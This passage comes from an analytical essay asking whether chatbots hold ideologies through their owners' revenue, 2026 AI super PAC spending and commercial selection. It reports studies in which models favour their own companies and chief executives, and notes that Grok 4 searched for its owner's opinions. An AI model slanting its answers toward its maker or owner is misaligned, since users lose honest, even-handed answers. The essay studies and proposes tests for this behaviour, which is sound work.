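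Schaul doesn't say whether the Post's prompt replaced Gab's instructions. If it did, that would explain the contrast, because Arya's right-wing lean would come mostly from those instructions and the underlying weights would lean left, as most models' weights do. The contrast could also have arisen because Gab switched to a different model between the two tests, or because answering a multiple-choice quiz is a different task from writing 30 words on a political question.

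Gab could find out whether Arya's right-wing answers come from its instructions or from the model itself by asking one version of Arya the same questions with and without the instructions. If the answers stayed right-wing without them, Gab would have changed the model, and another company that licensed the weights should expect the same politics. If the answers moved to the left, that company would be licensing an ordinary left-leaning model.

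## Ownership and revenue as grounds

A company that licensed Arya's weights would be paying Gab, whatever political lean the weights have, and some critics think such fees matter more than a model's answers. Their argument is strongest when a model's owners spend money to influence the laws that govern the model. A baker's political donation usually has nothing to do with bread, but an AI company's leaders can use wealth from a chatbot to help elect politicians who will let them build and sell chatbots with fewer restrictions, which may bring in more money for the next election. On this view, a chatbot is part of its owners' politics because it helps fund them, regardless of the content of its answers.

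### Political spending and boycotts

In the US, much of this money goes through *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The table lists some gifts to both networks and to Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC.

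| Donor | Recipient | Amount | What the recipient wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Leading the Future | $50 million | Light regulation |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Light regulation |
| Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 | Light regulation |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Stronger safeguards |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First | $1 million | Stronger safeguards |
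| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | Over $215,000 | Tighter safety rules |

The first three rows come from official filings. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists Perplexity's gift, $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans, and half of the Andreessen Horowitz money. The other half appears in Leading the Future's report for the following three months. Anthropic (2026) announced the second half of its $40 million in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports Amodei's gift, and *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports the employees' donations.

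Anthropic says nobody can use its donations to influence a candidate's election. But Public First Action, the non-profit that received the donations, is tied to three super PACs that support candidates, as Axios (2026) notes.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

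These gifts are weak evidence that the donors lean left or right, because each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. According to InternetUA, Greg Brockman has described the couple as single-issue donors focused on AI. Their separate gift to MAGA Inc., the pro-Trump committee, looks more partisan, whatever the motive. But a view on AI regulation is only one position, and Philip Converse's criterion of constraint requires several connected positions. Even the owners' political spending may therefore reflect a business interest more than an ideology.

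The MAGA Inc. gift became a main argument for boycotting ChatGPT. By June 2026, QuitGPT's organisers claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). QuitGPT has also brought together more than 50 organisations to ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future.

### The company, the customer and the model

People use these donations to support three separate claims: that the company has political aims, that its customers share responsibility for what the money does, and that its model holds an ideology.

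*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives a good account of how a company can have aims. On their view, a group is an agent if it forms beliefs and goals through its own procedures, which can differ from those of its members, and acts on them. Suppose the three directors of Tern's developer are deciding whether to fund a campaign against an AI bill. They agree to fund it only if the bill would harm the company and a campaign could stop it.

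| Director | Would the bill harm the company? | Could a campaign stop it? | Should the company fund a campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent, so the company can't adopt all of them. If its rule is to vote on the first two questions and follow the result, it will fund a campaign that two of its three directors oppose. The company then has a political aim that most of its directors don't share.

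If we can't infer a director's politics from the company's, we have even less reason to infer the model's, since the model plays no part in the decision. Giving the model a vote wouldn't change this, because it could be in director B's position. The OpenAI employees who funded Guardrails Alliance show that people inside a company can oppose its president's politics.

List and Pettit's account also makes the claim about the company harder to prove, because a leader's private donation is not automatically the company's. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that Brockman acted in a personal capacity. The two filings support this for Leading the Future up to March 2026, since every dollar donors gave it in that period came from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity.

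Others think OpenAI is more involved than it admits. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* points out that Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, was among those who advised on setting up the network. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI among the companies and individuals that together gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. That could be consistent with OpenAI's statement, which doesn't mention gifts to non-profit groups. On List and Pettit's view, we would need to know whether OpenAI adopted Leading the Future's aims through its own decision-making, for instance whether Lehane gave the advice as part of his job.

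The claim about customers is plausible, since someone who pays a company while knowing how its owners spend their money contributes slightly to that spending, but the connection is weak. The Brockmans have a fortune of almost $30 billion, according to InternetUA. Their gift to Leading the Future was less than 0.1 per cent of that, so they could have afforded it even if the company had far fewer subscribers. Subscribers' fees also help to pay the employees who gave to the other side, although the Brockmans' gift was more than a hundred times larger than theirs.

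A boycott can still work by making a donation embarrassing. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff he withdrew the rest of his promised gift to Leading the Future because the matter had become a distraction. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits pressure from inside the company. Whatever part the boycott played, Brockman's reversal required no change to ChatGPT.

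### The same model under a different owner

We can test whether ownership gives a model an ideology by changing the owner and keeping the weights the same. Perplexity, a donor to Leading the Future, released R1 1776, its retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. Someone who downloads R1 1776 and runs it on her own computer pays Perplexity nothing. If Perplexity charged her to use the same weights, her money would go to a company that funds the campaign for light regulation. On the revenue ground, the model would have one ideology on her computer and another on Perplexity's, even if it gave her identical answers.

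Selling a model would also immediately change its ideology, as would a switch in its owners' donations. ChatGPT would have moved towards the deregulation camp on 12 September 2025, the date the filing gives for the Brockmans' gifts. It would also have a different ideology for paying users than for free users, unless we count the other ways free users help the company.

A defender could reply that some properties depend on where the money goes. A conflict diamond is one whose sale funds a war, and a chemically identical stone from a peaceful mine isn't one. "This chatbot funds deregulation" could be true in the same way, and we could check it against company accounts and election filings. The defender is right about such properties, but they don't show that the model holds an ideology. Nobody thinks a conflict diamond favors the war, and a buyer who avoids one is objecting to what the seller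 does with the money. The reason to avoid the chatbot is likewise about its owner, so it isn't a reason to ascribe an ideology to the model.

### When an interest explains the answers

A better version of the ownership claim concerns what the model's answers do for the owner rather than what the fees do. According to Buchanan and Levinson, functionalist theories hold that ideologies exist *because* they support unjust social orders. A model's answers could be ideological in this sense if they served the owner's interests and the model kept giving them because they did.

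The difficulty is to explain how a benefit could keep its own cause in place. Buchanan and Levinson note that Marx never clearly explained how ideology makes workers compliant, and that Jon Elster reads Marx as offering an ordinary causal account based on individual behaviour. Biology has a mechanism of the right kind. Hearts pump blood, and animals have hearts because their ancestors survived by having hearts that pumped well. For a language model, the equivalent would be commercial selection, which needs four steps:

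1. Different versions of the model give different answers on subjects that matter to the owner, such as AI regulation.
2. Some of these answers benefit the owner, for example by making users less keen on regulation.
3. Because of that benefit, the owner keeps the versions that gave those answers and drops the others.
4. Later versions inherit the tendency, perhaps because the developer trains them on the earlier ones' output.

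The pursuit of revenue could lead a company to keep a chatbot that defends its interests, even if nobody intended that. Suppose a company tries two versions of a chatbot on separate groups of users. Version A calls a proposed tax on AI companies risky, and version B calls it sensible. If more of A's users renew their subscriptions, the company may keep A without anyone reading what it wrote about the tax. Deliberately training a model to defend the company would instead be a matter of the developer's intentions.

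But users renew when they like the answers, and these may not be the answers that help the owner politically. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Commercial selection among customers with these views could easily favour a chatbot that criticises its owner's industry.

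Selection through changes in the law seems even less likely. A company would have to notice that one version of its chatbot had made legislation slightly more favourable, but companies replace their models much faster than legislatures change laws. Leading the Future's spending against Bores was deliberate and easy to trace, yet the winner was another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. The effect of a chatbot's tone would be far harder to detect. Selection is more plausible where the benefit is quick and easy to measure, for example if a chatbot recommended its owner's products.

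### Whether models favour their makers

Some evidence suggests that models favour the companies that make them, but it doesn't fit commercial selection very well. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji gave widely used models word-association tasks. The models tended to pair positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives more than with those of competitors. But when the researchers persuaded a model that it was a rival company's model, it favoured the rival.

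If selection had shaped the weights to serve one company, we would expect the model's preference for that company to survive a change of name. A preference that follows the name looks more like part of a persona, perhaps because people in the training text usually speak well of their own employers. It would also shift to a new owner who rewrote the system prompt. Speaking well of a company is not in itself a political position, since a model could praise OpenAI and still argue for strict government regulation of it.

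Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions are a more political case, but xAI changed the model's instructions to stop them, even though they favoured the company's owner.

The dispute between the two super PAC networks offers a better test. Researchers could ask Claude and ChatGPT about issues on which Anthropic and Leading the Future disagree, such as whether a national law should override state AI laws. If each model favoured its own company's side, they could tell Claude that it was ChatGPT, and ChatGPT that it was Claude, to see whether the preference changed with the name. OpenAI says no outside group represents its views, so researchers should take its position from its own policy statements rather than from Brockman's donations.

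Even clear evidence of a preference would not show that the preference persists *because* it helps the company. To show that, researchers would need the developer's records of which versions it rejected and why. If the company chose between versions on speed and coding ability alone, and the preference was equally common in the versions it kept and those it rejected, the functional explanation would fail.

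### The dominant ideology hypothesis

A Marxist can accept that models don't serve their particular owners but argue that they serve owners as a class. In *Propaganda is All You Need*, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) proposes that most large language models express what Marxists call the dominant ideology, a view of society that serves the ruling class but passes for objective truth. AI companies are capitalist businesses, so Kronlund-Drouault expects them to align their models with the interests of their class. The models' apparent neutrality then counts as evidence for the hypothesis, because a dominant ideology would look neutral.

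This makes it hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. Kronlund-Drouault says that models from the French company Mistral are slightly to the left of GPT and Claude, which he attributes to France's more left-wing politics. He adds that this doesn't mean Mistral departs from the dominant ideology. He treats Grok as more reactionary than its rivals but keeps the general claim. If neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning models are all compatible with the hypothesis, a model's position on the left–right scale can't test it. He concedes that a simple version of the hypothesis can't explain conflicts over gender.

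We can make the hypothesis testable by dividing it into three claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the general thesis is that the ruling class forms beliefs that reflect or serve its interest in staying in power, and that the subordinate classes remain subordinate because they largely adopt those beliefs. For language models, the three claims are that the answers reflect or serve the owners' interest, that users accept the answers, and that the owners' interest helps explain why the models give them.

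| Part of the hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Models argue less willingly for public ownership of large companies than for equally radical changes that don't threaten owners | They argue equally well for both |
| Acceptance | People who discuss the economy with a model become less willing to challenge private ownership | Their views stay the same or move the other way |
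| Explanation | The pattern is weaker in models whose developers have no commercial interest | Non-profit developers' models show it just as strongly |

Existing results mostly concern the content of models' answers, and they are mixed. Debevc and colleagues got mostly left-leaning economic answers from Google's largest Gemma model, which we would not expect if companies trained models to defend free markets. But a Marxist can answer that higher taxes and better welfare make capitalism more stable. This reply is fair as long as the Marxist also says which answers would threaten capitalism and accepts it as counterevidence if models give those answers freely.

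Acceptance is a weak point in the general thesis too. The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argued in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980) that subordinate classes often did not accept the ruling ideas, and complied for practical reasons, such as needing a wage. Similarly, a chatbot could defend private ownership every day without persuading many of its users.

OLMo would be a useful comparison for testing whether ownership and revenue explain the pattern, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit. If OLMo were just as reluctant as commercial models to argue for public ownership, a Marxist could say that the web text it learned from already carries the dominant ideology. That may be true, but it would attribute the reluctance to the society that wrote the text rather than to who owns the model or profits from it.
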